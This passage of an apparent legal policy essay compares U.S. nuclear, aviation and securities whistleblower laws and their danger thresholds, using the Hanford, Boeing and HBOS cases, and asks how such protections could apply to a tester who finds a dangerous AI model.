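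An engineer can therefore call an accident credible without expecting it to happen. The label means that the plant's owner must prepare for it. Regulators can change which accidents owners must prepare for. The tsunami that flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was higher than its designers had allowed for, and the NRC then required American plants to prepare for some events beyond their design basis.

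Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act requires directors and senior officers of nuclear companies and their suppliers to notify the NRC when they learn of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard". Part 21 of the NRC's regulations defines this as a loss of safety function that causes "a major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". Under Part 21, a company normally has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect. Once a responsible officer learns that the defect is real, the NRC must receive a first notice within two days.

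The Part 21 definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability. If a plant's backup pumps would fail to start, the public has lost some protection, even if the plant never needs the pumps. The worker who finds the fault has to know what the pumps are for, but she doesn't have to estimate how many people might die without them. A similar AI statute could cover the failure of a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, but somebody would first have to specify which safeguards a developer must have.

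Part 140 does count casualties. It implements the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents and makes companies give up certain legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To declare one, the NRC must find that an event caused a substantial release or substantial radiation levels off the site. It must also find substantial damage there, which it can do in any of these ways:

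- Within 30 days, at least five people off the site have died or gone to hospital with physical injuries from the material.
- One person has suffered at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people have each suffered $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The NRC may count probable future financial losses, but only after an event has occurred. Even Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, did not meet the thresholds. Such thresholds suit a compensation scheme because officials can count patients and add up losses. A worker who notices a faulty valve has no harm to measure yet, and section 211 does not require her to measure any. Design-basis analysis and Part 21 are more useful to her because both deal with what could happen.

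### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons for more than forty years. It stores over 50 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks near the Columbia River, and many of the tanks have leaked. The Department of Energy hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel hired URS as its main subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis, a URS engineer, managed research for the plant.

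Tamosaitis (2011) explained the hazards to a Senate subcommittee. The waste is a slurry about as thick as ketchup, and the plant must keep it well mixed inside large vessels. If the mixing is too weak, solids settle at the bottom, where plutonium particles could collect and start a nuclear chain reaction, called a criticality. Trapped hydrogen could also build up and explode. Engineers could hardly change the design once the plant was running, because much of the equipment would be inaccessible.

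In the spring of 2010, Tamosaitis concluded that there was too little data on whether heavy solids would settle, and he recommended more testing. He did not need to claim that an explosion was likely. Mixing was the last open item among 28 technical problems that an outside review had found. Bechtel wanted to declare it resolved by the end of June, but Tamosaitis wanted until September. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014), missing the June date would have put a $6 million fee for Bechtel at risk.

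When the deadline arrived, Tamosaitis presented a list of about fifty concerns and emailed several consultants, hoping they would object. On 1 July Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, wrote to a senior URS manager: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The next day, another URS manager took Tamosaitis off the project and told him to leave the site immediately. URS later put him in a basement office with two copying machines and almost no work. Tamosaitis told the senators that Bechtel got nearly $5 million of the fee.

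He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations. Its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages. The Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) left the retaliation claim to others but found that managers at the Department and its contractors suppressed technical dissent. The Board closed the matter in July 2019 after concluding that the Department had dealt with the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

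The investigators also found evidence about one of the accidents Tamosaitis feared, a criticality. The plant's criticality analysis assumed that plutonium dioxide particles in the waste were no larger than 10 microns. A report delivered to the project in August 2010 found that this assumption was not cautious enough, but managers did nothing with the report until February 2011. They then concluded, initially, that they might no longer be able to treat a criticality as "incredible". If further work confirmed this, they would have to change the plant's safety strategy and perhaps its design. They reached this conclusion because of the doubt about particle size, without any new estimate of how many people the accident would kill.

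Tamosaitis filed his employment complaint with the Labor Department on 30 July 2010. Section 211 calls for an investigation within 30 days and an order within 90, but the Department had not ruled after a year, so he used his right to sue in federal court. (Sanders also had to go to court for this reason.) The district judge ended Tamosaitis's case before trial, partly because he thought Bechtel alone was responsible for the removal.

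In November 2014, the Ninth Circuit revived the claim against the URS company that employed Tamosaitis. The court held that an employer who punishes a whistleblower to satisfy a customer cannot escape liability if it knows that the customer wants to retaliate, and that Tamosaitis had a constitutional right to a jury. By then URS had laid him off. In August 2015, its new owner, AECOM, settled for $4.1 million while denying that the company had retaliated. The Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015) called the payment one of the largest to a whistleblower in the Energy Department's cleanup programme. It also reported that the Energy Secretary, Steven Chu, had halted construction of two of the plant's main buildings.

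Other awards have been much smaller. OSHA ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to reinstate a nuclear worker and pay $123,460 in back wages and interest, according to EHS Today's *Tennessee Valley Authority Must Reinstate Former Employee*. Shelly Doss, who had reported environmental violations at Hanford, won reinstatement and $30,000 in damages.

No court decided whether Tamosaitis's warnings related "definitively and specifically" to safety, because URS conceded that section 211 protected them. After *Sanders*, another employer might contest the point with an argument that was not available in 2010. The Safety Board found that the project already knew about and was tracking the technical issues Tamosaitis raised, just as Energy Northwest already knew about its missing badge. Tamosaitis would probably still win, because he had worked on the problem himself,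 pressed his concerns for months, and objected that managers were about to close the issue without solving it.

### What a regulator's analysis gives the worker

Tamosaitis could give a concrete warning without estimating odds or a death toll because the builders had to show that their design was safe. Insufficient testing was therefore a shortcoming in itself. Chambers had no comparable analysis behind her prediction about the monuments.

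An accident analysis breaks a catastrophe down into assumptions that specialists can check separately. One engineer knows how large the plutonium particles are, and another knows whether the pumps can stir them. Either can report that an assumption is wrong, and the analysis describes the other steps from the fault to the disaster. So neither has to defend a forecast of the whole accident, most of which lies outside their expertise.

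Section 211 also lets a regulator decide whether the danger is real without deciding whether the worker deserves compensation. A worker fired for good reasons may still have found a faulty valve. The NRC and the Energy Department may not delay action on an alleged substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the worker loses that case, they may not count the loss as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist.

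The NRC has a separate procedure for disagreements among its own staff. An employee can submit a written "differing professional opinion." Managers then appoint a panel, including someone from a list the employee proposes, to review it and recommend a response. The employee can appeal the decision to a senior official. Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his view in 2014, but it had to answer his technical argument first. The procedure would also cover a dispute over how seriously to take a known problem, which section 211 may not protect after *Sanders*.

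Official analyses can be wrong, however, and the people who control them may resist correction. In July 2009, a Bechtel study found that radioactive particles at Hanford would settle at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second. The Energy Department's policy was to use 1.0. Slower particles stay in the air longer and travel further, so using the official figure could underestimate the public's dose. Two senior Department officials testified that nobody had shown them the study, and the Department learned the right range only after it hired a consultant in the autumn of 2010. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, top Department managers also admonished an expert witness who would not defend the official figure at a public hearing.

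The Energy Department had a conflict of interest at Hanford because it was responsible for safety and also needed the plant finished. In one email about Tamosaitis, its staff invited Bechtel to use the message to "accelerate staffing changes". The Safety Board was a better judge of his warning because it did not run the project or earn fees from it.

A worker may also find it harder to warn of an accident that the official analysis treats as not credible. Unless she can identify a mistaken assumption in the analysis, her employer can use it as evidence that her fear is unreasonable. But she at least knows what she has to disprove. The AI tester has no official analysis to correct, so she would have to work out for herself how the model's instructions could lead to mass casualties.

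## Aviation safety reports

Airliner designers must follow a published scale that sets a maximum probability for each kind of failure, with the lowest maximum for failures that would destroy the plane. An engineer who finds that a design exceeds one of these limits can report a broken rule even if nobody expects a crash. Section 42121 of title 49 of the United States Code protects her from retaliation. Lawyers call it AIR21, after the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, which Congress passed in 2000.

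### What AIR21 protects

AIR21 protects a worker who informs her employer or the federal government about an actual or alleged violation of "any order, regulation, or standard" of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or of other federal law on aviation safety. The current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, also protects people who start, testify in or help with proceedings about such violations. All of these protections require an actual or alleged violation, and AIR21 lacks the catch-all about "the purposes" of the law that is available to nuclear workers.

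Still, the FAA regulates so much that a worker who sees a danger can usually find a rule it breaks. OSHA also handles AIR21 complaints, and its *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026) lists typical subjects of protected reports, including falsified records, inadequate training, improper repairs, defects in the production of parts, and instructions not to write up faults. The worker doesn't have to name the rule, but her report must be specific enough for the employer or the government to investigate.

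According to OSHA, the worker must sincerely believe that someone has broken a rule, is breaking one now or is "likely" to break one, and the belief must be reasonable for a person with her training and experience. She is still protected if her belief is reasonable but wrong. OSHA's guide is inconsistent about how widely her peers must agree with her, which matters when experts are divided. In one sentence it is enough that a reasonable person might share the belief, in another a reasonable person "would" share it, and the worksheet at the end uses "could".

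In this test, "likely" describes the violation. The worker does not have to show that an accident is likely.

A worker's motive for reporting matters little. OSHA's worksheet mentions a "good faith belief", but this only means an honest one. AIR21 penalizes bad faith only in a retaliation complaint, not in the original safety report, and the penalty is an award of up to $1,000 towards a winning employer's legal fees. However, AIR21 does not protect workers who deliberately break a safety rule without instructions from the employer.

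### The extension to manufacturers

At first, AIR21 covered only airlines and their contractors and subcontractors, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2001). People who built planes had to argue that their employer was an airline's contractor. According to a Department of Labor summary (2021), OSHA rejected a complaint against the manufacturer Bombardier partly because it was not an airline, but administrative judges later let the case continue.

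Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Claims Journal (2025) links both crashes to a flawed flight control system, MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Four current or former Boeing employees contacted an FAA hotline about possible problems, but only after the second crash, according to BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system*.

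Congress extended AIR21 in December 2020 through the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* (2020). AIR21 now covers companies that hold FAA certificates to design or build aircraft, as well as their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. An engineer at one of these companies can therefore report that a design breaks certification rules before any airline has flown it.

### One in a billion

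The main certification rule for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to "failure conditions", such as the loss of all flight controls, that result from one or more faults. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. California's AI law, by comparison, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

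The guidance gives this scale:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
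| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Aviation's probability limits address how far the severity of a harm can make up for its low likelihood, a question *Chambers* left unresolved for federal employees. A failure that would kill one passenger is acceptable at a probability of one in ten million per hour, but a failure that would destroy the plane must be at least a hundred times less likely.

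The one-in-a-billion figure came from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total for a whole plane was impractical, so the regulators assumed that a plane had no more than a hundred such failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

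The phrase "extremely improbable" is in the regulation, so it has more legal force than the figure of one in a billion, which comes from nonbinding guidance. The FAA may accept a probability up to three times higher than that figure. It may also reject a design that meets the figure if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Suppose a new airliner has 50 planes in service, each flying 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 200,000 hours. If a particular catastrophic failure has a one in a billion chance of happening per flight hour, the fleet should suffer it about once in 5,000 years. An engineer then discovers that a backup valve fails more often than the safety analysis assumed, and that the probability of losing both valves, and with them the plane, is really one in ten million per hour. Across the fleet, that is 0.02 expected crashes a year, or about one every 50 years.

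The chance of a crash from this cause in the next year is 2 per cent, but the design misses its target by a factor of 100. Under the *Chambers* factors, the engineer's employer could call the danger improbable. Under AIR21, she needs only a reasonable belief that the design violates section 25.1309, and her failure data support that belief.

She also has no reason to wait for stronger evidence of harm. If airlines eventually fly 1,000 of these planes for the same number of hours each, the fault will destroy one every two and a half years on average. Her report is most useful while the fleet is small and a crash is still unlikely.

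Her argument depends on the severity rating as well as the failure rate. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. An engineer who disputed that rating would have had a stronger case than Sanders, the nuclear manager who lost because he had only disagreed with the grade his company gave a report. If she was right about the severity, the design did not comply with section 25.1309, and she could report that as an alleged violation.

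### When nobody can calculate the odds

The valve engineer can calculate the probability of failure because valves are alike and fail often enough to provide data. The tester who found that an AI model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon has no comparable data about terrorists. But some of the FAA's requirements don't depend on calculating a probability, and legislators could adapt them to AI.

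Aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The FAA normally refuses to treat such a failure as extremely improbable, however low the manufacturer's estimate of its probability, unless the failure is physically implausible or could be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions. An AI rule might similarly forbid a developer to rely on a single safeguard against helping with biological weapons. A tester could then report that one jailbreak gets past all the safeguards, without estimating who might use it.

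The FAA also exempts some emergency equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, from section 25.1309's probability limits. The agency considers the probability of an evacuation impossible to determine because so many different events can lead to one, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A worker who finds that a required feature is missing can report a violation, whatever the odds of an evacuation. This seems a better model for AI than a one-in-a-billion limit, at least until somebody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack with any confidence. A regulator would have to decide which safeguards are necessary and revise the list as models change.

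### John Barnett at Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. In November 2010 he became a quality manager at its factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, which builds the 787 Dreamliner. He filed an AIR21 complaint on 16 January 2017, took medical leave a week later and retired on 1 March.

His *First Amended Complaint*, which became public in 2024, contains these allegations:

- In 2014 he found that floorboard fasteners were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring and electrical boxes. He wanted them removed because they might cause short circuits, but a manager told him that removing the ceiling panels to clean would cost too much.
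- Mechanics took parts from one plane and put them in another without recording it.
- Defective parts went missing, and another group closed the records without investigating.
- In 2016, 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles failed to release oxygen in a test. Managers took him off the investigation.
- In September 2016 a manager took a defective part from a scrap bin and gave it to production staff to install.

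Barnett also alleged that managers punished him for putting problems in writing. According to the complaint, his performance score fell from 40 to 16, on a scale where 18 was satisfactory. Under a 2014 corrective plan, he had to use meetings and phone calls and stop using email to "argue or stress a point or quality requirement". He said managers had blocked him from other jobs at Boeing and eventually forced him out. Boeing told the BBC he had long planned to retire and had left voluntarily.

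None of Barnett's reports depended on the odds of a crash. Section 25.1309 concerns a plane's design, and the guidance assumes that the manufacturer builds the plane as approved. Barnett complained mainly that Boeing was not building its planes as approved, or was not keeping the records to prove that it was. FAA rules require a manufacturer to track and document defects, so a lost part or a false record can be a violation even if the plane flies safely for thirty years.

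The FAA looked into some of the alleged defects. The BBC reported the FAA's findings on the missing parts and the oxygen bottles, and Claims Journal (2019) reported an FAA spokesman's comments on the slivers.

| Allegation | What the FAA found | Boeing's response |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts went missing | At least 53 parts were lost, and Boeing had to take remedial action | It had fully resolved the findings |
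| Metal slivers lay on the wiring | Inspectors found slivers on several planes that Boeing had certified as free of them | A Boeing official called press coverage of the factory distorted |
| Oxygen bottles failed, and managers did nothing | It could not substantiate the claim of inaction, because Boeing said it was working on the problem | Some bottles from a supplier had not worked properly, but it removed them and put no defective bottles on planes |

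Barnett argued that a quarter of the oxygen bottles on 787s in service would fail in an emergency. His evidence doesn't establish this, because the tested bottles came from stock. Boeing said that it tests the oxygen systems several times before delivery and that they undergo regular tests afterwards.

Even so, he had good reason to press for an investigation, because a defect of this kind can be serious even though a cabin rarely loses pressure. Passengers would discover a failed bottle only after the cabin had lost pressure. Engineers call a fault that stays hidden like this a latent failure. Where a latent failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic, the FAA's 2024 guidance limits the probability of the latent one to 1 in 1,000. A failure rate of 25 per cent is 250 times that limit. However, the 787 was originally designed before this guidance was issued, and the FAA did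 not find that the bottles posed a catastrophic risk.

### The end of the case

OSHA dismissed Barnett's complaint. OSHA's chief of staff relayed the explanation that "there wasn't evidence that there was a violation of the underlying laws" in a March 2024 email reproduced by SkyGoFly, an aviation site. If "underlying laws" meant the FAA's rules, OSHA applied the wrong test, since a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. That conclusion would also be hard to reconcile with the FAA's finding that parts were missing. But the phrase might have meant that OSHA saw no evidence of retaliation, which would be a proper ground for dismissal.

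The case went to the Labor Department's administrative judges in February 2021. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case’s Legal Docket* (2024) lists the orders that followed. In May 2022 a judge refused to dismiss part of the case. According to Fortune (2024), the judge wrote that the complaint "adequately alleges a pattern of retaliatory conduct" amounting to a hostile work environment. Barnett still had to prove those allegations. In November 2022 the tribunal dismissed Boeing's counterclaim for breach of contract. In late 2023 Barnett won two orders for more disclosure of evidence, one of which granted only part of his request.

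By early 2024 he had waited seven years without a hearing on the merits. AIR21 gives OSHA 60 days to investigate and calls for "expeditious" hearings, but a worker cannot move the case to federal court when the Labor Department is late. Nuclear law allowed Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer, to do so. Advocates quoted by Whistleblower Network News blame the delays in AIR21 cases on understaffing and a lack of resources.

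Barnett died in Charleston on 9 March 2024, during a break in several days of sworn questioning for the case. AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case* reported that he was 62 and that the authorities ruled his death a suicide. According to Fortune (2025), his family continued the AIR21 case and sued Boeing for wrongful death in March 2025, alleging that its treatment of him caused the illness that led to his suicide.

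Boeing agreed in September 2025 to pay at least $50,000 to settle the wrongful death suit, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs. It denied responsibility for Barnett's death. A separate confidential agreement covered the remaining claims, including the AIR21 case, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Settles Whistleblower Suit Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). No judge decided whether Boeing had retaliated against Barnett. The FAA's findings support some of what he said about the planes, but they don't show why his managers treated him as they did.

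### Reports with no danger threshold

AIR21 helps a worker only after her employer has punished her. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is meant to collect warnings before an accident. On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

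NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything they think affects safety, such as a near miss, a confusing chart or an exhausted crew. They don't have to identify a violation or show that an accident is likely, and the system sets no minimum level of harm. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove identifying details and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

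The FAA encourages people to report their own mistakes by offering limited immunity. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will normally not fine the person or suspend her licence, provided she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and she must not have had another in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. The immunity does not bind her employer, so a pilot whose airline fires her over a report still has to rely on AIR21.

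The ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about minor events. NASA can read a weak report and take no further action, without having to hold a hearing on whether the reporter's fear was reasonable. Weak reports are therefore easy to handle, even though the figure could support the fear that a broad disclosure category would produce a large number of them.

Retaliation claims are far rarer, because a worker must have been punished for her report and be willing to fight her employer, perhaps for years. Boeing has about 170,000 employees, but OSHA received only 32 whistleblower complaints against it in three years, according to SkyGoFly, and five were still open in the spring of 2024. Some of the 32 may not concern aviation, since OSHA enforces many whistleblower laws.

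The ASRS is an imperfect model for AI reporting. Many people write to the ASRS because they want immunity for a slip of their own, and an AI worker who reports her employer would have no such incentive. NASA's analysts also have decades of experience with near misses, while a new AI office would have to learn which reports matter. With too few staff, it might leave a serious warning unread among the trivial ones. A legislature can reduce that risk by paying for enough expert readers. Raising the danger threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would discourage workers with good evidence of an unlikely disaster, such as the engineer with the faulty valve.

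## Financial risk reports and the meaning of materiality

A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about anything important, including important events that may never happen. Judges have therefore had to decide how likely and how large a possible disaster must be to count as important. Under their test, a very large loss can count even if it is unlikely. American whistleblowing laws for finance workers don't use this test to decide which warnings to protect. The main law protects only warnings about breaches of law. Another, for bank employees, also protects warnings about danger, but only danger to "public health or safety".

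### What section 806 protects

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 of the Act, under which Trevor Murray sued UBS, forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report certain violations. The current text, in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also covers many of their subsidiaries and the credit rating agencies. It protects an employee who reports conduct that she reasonably believes to be:

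- mail fraud
- fraud by wire, radio or television
- bank fraud
- securities fraud
- a breach of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets
- a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

An employee can report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to investigate, but not to the press.

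All six items are violations, so a danger matters only if somebody commits fraud or breaks a securities rule in connection with it. But SEC rules require public companies to describe the material risks of investing in them, and a company that hides a danger from investors may break those rules. Suppose the tester who found that an AI model helps with biological weapons works for a public company that has told investors its models refuse such requests. Section 806 may protect her if she reports that the company has misled its shareholders about the danger, but not if she reports only that the model is dangerous.

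The U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board's *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011) divides "reasonably believes" into two requirements. The employee must actually have believed that the conduct broke one of the listed laws (the subjective part). Her belief must also be reasonable for someone with her training and experience who knew the same facts (the objective part), so a lawyer may face a higher standard than a nurse.

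The objective part depends on the wording of section 806. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transp* (2021), the Second Circuit contrasted that wording with the railroad law, which protects workers who report hazards "in good faith", and held that a railroad worker needs only an honest belief that the hazard exists. Employers in that circuit, at least, can no longer argue that the hazard must be real.

### The end of "definitively and specifically"

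Parexel tested drugs for manufacturers at a hospital in Baltimore. In March 2006 Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that four patients' charts in a trial for AstraZeneca did not record when the patients had taken their cognitive tests. According to her complaint, a colleague filled the gaps with the current time, and the trial's coordinator told Neuschafer it was "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, a manager who had seen the exchange, reported the false entries too, and later reported false times for blood samples. Parexel fired Sylvester in June and Neuschafer in August.

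An administrative judge dismissed both complaints without a hearing. He relied on a rule the Review Board had borrowed from nuclear cases in 2006, which required a report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws.

The Review Board reversed his decision in 2011. The phrase was meant to limit a vague catch-all in nuclear law, but Section 806 has no such catch-all and names the laws it covers. A worker therefore needs a reasonable belief that the conduct violates one of those laws, and her report does not have to prove the connection between the two.

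The Review Board also removed several other obstacles:

- The violation need not have happened yet. It is enough that the employee reasonably believes, from facts she knows, that it is likely to happen.
- The report need not concern shareholders, because only the last of the six items is limited to fraud against them.
- The employee need not show that the conduct had every element of fraud, such as intent or a loss to investors.
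- She need not show that the violation was "material", meaning important enough to matter to investors, although a trivial complaint might still fail.

The change about future violations was large. Courts had previously required a present violation and rejected reports that depended on events that might not happen, according to *Reconstituted ARB Expanding Sarbanes Oxley Whistleblower Protections*, an article from the employment law firm Littler.

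As in aviation law, "likely" applies to the violation, not the harm. An employee who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her company will commit fraud next year is not protected, but she may be if she thinks the company is already hiding a 2 per cent chance of bankruptcy.

### How the courts responded

Several federal appeals courts had adopted the old requirement, so the Review Board's change of mind did not settle the matter. The most careful response was the Second Circuit's decision in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014). Christian Nielsen managed fire engineers at AECOM, the company that later bought URS and settled with Walter Tamosaitis. He told managers in Dubai that one of his subordinates was letting people mark fire safety designs as approved when the subordinate had not reviewed them. AECOM fired Nielsen in June 2011.

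The court dropped the "definitively and specifically" standard. It reasoned that few employees have the training to recognise illegal conduct, and that section 806 depends on what the employee reasonably believes. The judges adopted the Review Board's reading because they found it persuasive, and declined to decide whether they had to defer to it. This has made the ruling more durable, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In an order in another case, the Second Circuit (2024) still used the *Nielsen* test.

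Nielsen still lost, because the court found the connection between the false approvals and shareholder fraud "too tenuous". He had argued that the approvals defrauded AECOM's shareholders by exposing the company to "extreme financial risk". But his complaint did not identify any important project that the approvals affected, or any federal law that required the reviews. It also did not describe a specific fire hazard, so he might have lost even if the statute had covered reports of danger. The link to investors was much stronger in the Parexel case, because the false data came from trials for major clients.

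In a footnote, the Second Circuit also doubted that the Review Board was right to drop the materiality requirement. The judges thought a belief cannot be reasonable if it is "wholly untethered" from the listed laws. If materiality is an element of securities fraud, an employee who alleges such fraud may need some reason to think investors would care. Her employer will probably argue this whenever the hidden danger is unlikely to cause harm.

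*Nielsen* is also stricter than *Sylvester* because the court required that a reasonable person in the employee's position "would have believed" that there was a violation, which is harder to show when her peers disagree.

### Probability and magnitude

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) is the leading case on what investors would care about. In September 1976, managers at Basic Incorporated, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, began merger talks with Combustion Engineering. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, and in December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold shares after the first denial sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

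The denials were unlawful only if the talks were material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. This test is easy to apply to something that has already happened, but harder to apply to merger talks, which often fail. For uncertain events, the Court adopted the Second Circuit's formula. Judges must balance "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude", considering all of the company's activity.

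The Court illustrated this with a remark by Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit, who wrote that being bought by a larger company is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death". News of such a merger can therefore become material at an early stage, even though most early talks fail.

Lawyers commonly treat the balancing as multiplication. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and faces one of these losses:

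| Possible event | Chance | Loss to shareholders | Chance times loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses a lawsuit | 80 per cent | $50 million | $40 million |
| A product disaster bankrupts it | 2 per cent | $10 billion | $200 million |
| A product disaster bankrupts it | 1 in a million | $10 billion | $10,000 |

A 2 per cent chance of bankruptcy counts five times as much as a lawsuit that the company will probably lose. A rule that ignored any event with less than an even chance of happening would count only the lawsuit. But even bankruptcy can be too unlikely to matter, and no sensible investor would pay attention to a one-in-a-million chance of it.

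This approach suits warnings about unlikely disasters better than the *Chambers* factors do. Applied to deaths, it would rank a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 above an 80 per cent chance of 60. It also depends on the evidence available at the time, so an accurate warning still has value if the disaster never comes.

The evidence does not have to be conclusive either. In a later Supreme Court case, Matrixx had not told investors about reports that its cold remedy Zicam might have destroyed some users' sense of smell. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that the reports could be material even if they did not show a statistically significant link. An AI tester with a few alarming results is in a similar position.

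Basic had asked for a simpler rule, under which merger talks would become material only when the companies agreed on price and structure. The Court accepted that this rule would be easier to follow, but rejected it because making any one fact decisive would leave out some important information or include some that was unimportant. The Court also refused to let the need for secrecy affect the definition of materiality. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about a merger, but that bears on whether it has a duty to speak, not on how important the merger is. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal also separates the two issues, protecting secrets by limiting the reporting channel.

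### What the formula leaves open

The Court did not say how large the product of chance and loss must be. In an NYU Law encyclopedia entry, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, Stephen Choi asks whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or some other sum. The threshold must also vary with the company's size, since an expected loss of $200 million is 2 per cent of a company worth $10 billion but only 0.02 per cent of one worth $1 trillion.

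Somebody also has to estimate the probability. For mergers, the Court suggested looking for signs of serious interest, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment banks and negotiations. A judge can check whether these signs exist, although they don't yield a percentage. Failed safety tests, near misses and missing safeguards could serve as similar evidence in a case about a disaster. Choi adds that jurors may overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Whistleblowers who warn of rare disasters will usually face people who underestimate the probability.

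A more basic problem with applying materiality to catastrophic risk is that it measures harm to investors. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, however much damage the company does to everyone else. Suppose the $10 billion company has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion. The expected loss to the public is $1 billion. Shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 million, or a thousandth of the company's value, so they might reasonably ignore a risk that the public should take very seriously.

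A legislature could solve this by counting deaths and public damage instead, but then the company's value would no longer limit the magnitude. A one in ten million chance of killing a billion people comes to 100 expected deaths, more than the 48 expected from an 80 per cent chance of killing 60. A worker could make almost any guess about the odds look serious by imagining a large enough disaster. A statute that borrowed the formula would need to set a minimum probability, or at least require concrete evidence that the disaster could happen.

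### Paul Moore at HBOS

The British bank HBOS was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, and it grew rapidly. Paul Moore, a barrister, became its head of regulatory risk in 2002. In February 2009, after the bank had collapsed, he told a parliamentary committee he had known that it was "going too fast" and that it discouraged challenge. Strategic Risk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* reports that he had considered this a serious risk to financial stability and had told the board to slow down. The Independent reported that he called Sir James Crosby, the bank's former chief executive, the "original architect" of the expansion.

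Moore wrote that account with hindsight. The Financial Services Authority (FSA, 2009), which then regulated British banks, examined its files and described his complaint differently. HBOS told him on 8 November 2004 that he would leave as part of a restructuring. He then went to the FSA, mainly to argue that the new group risk director lacked the integrity and experience for the job. He also made allegations about the bank's "overall risk framework".

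HBOS's audit committee asked KPMG, the bank's own auditor, to investigate. The FSA delayed its decision on the new director and satisfied itself that KPMG's team was independent. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people, including Moore. It found no evidence that the director was unfit, or that HBOS had dismissed Moore for doing his job too robustly. The FSA then approved the appointment.

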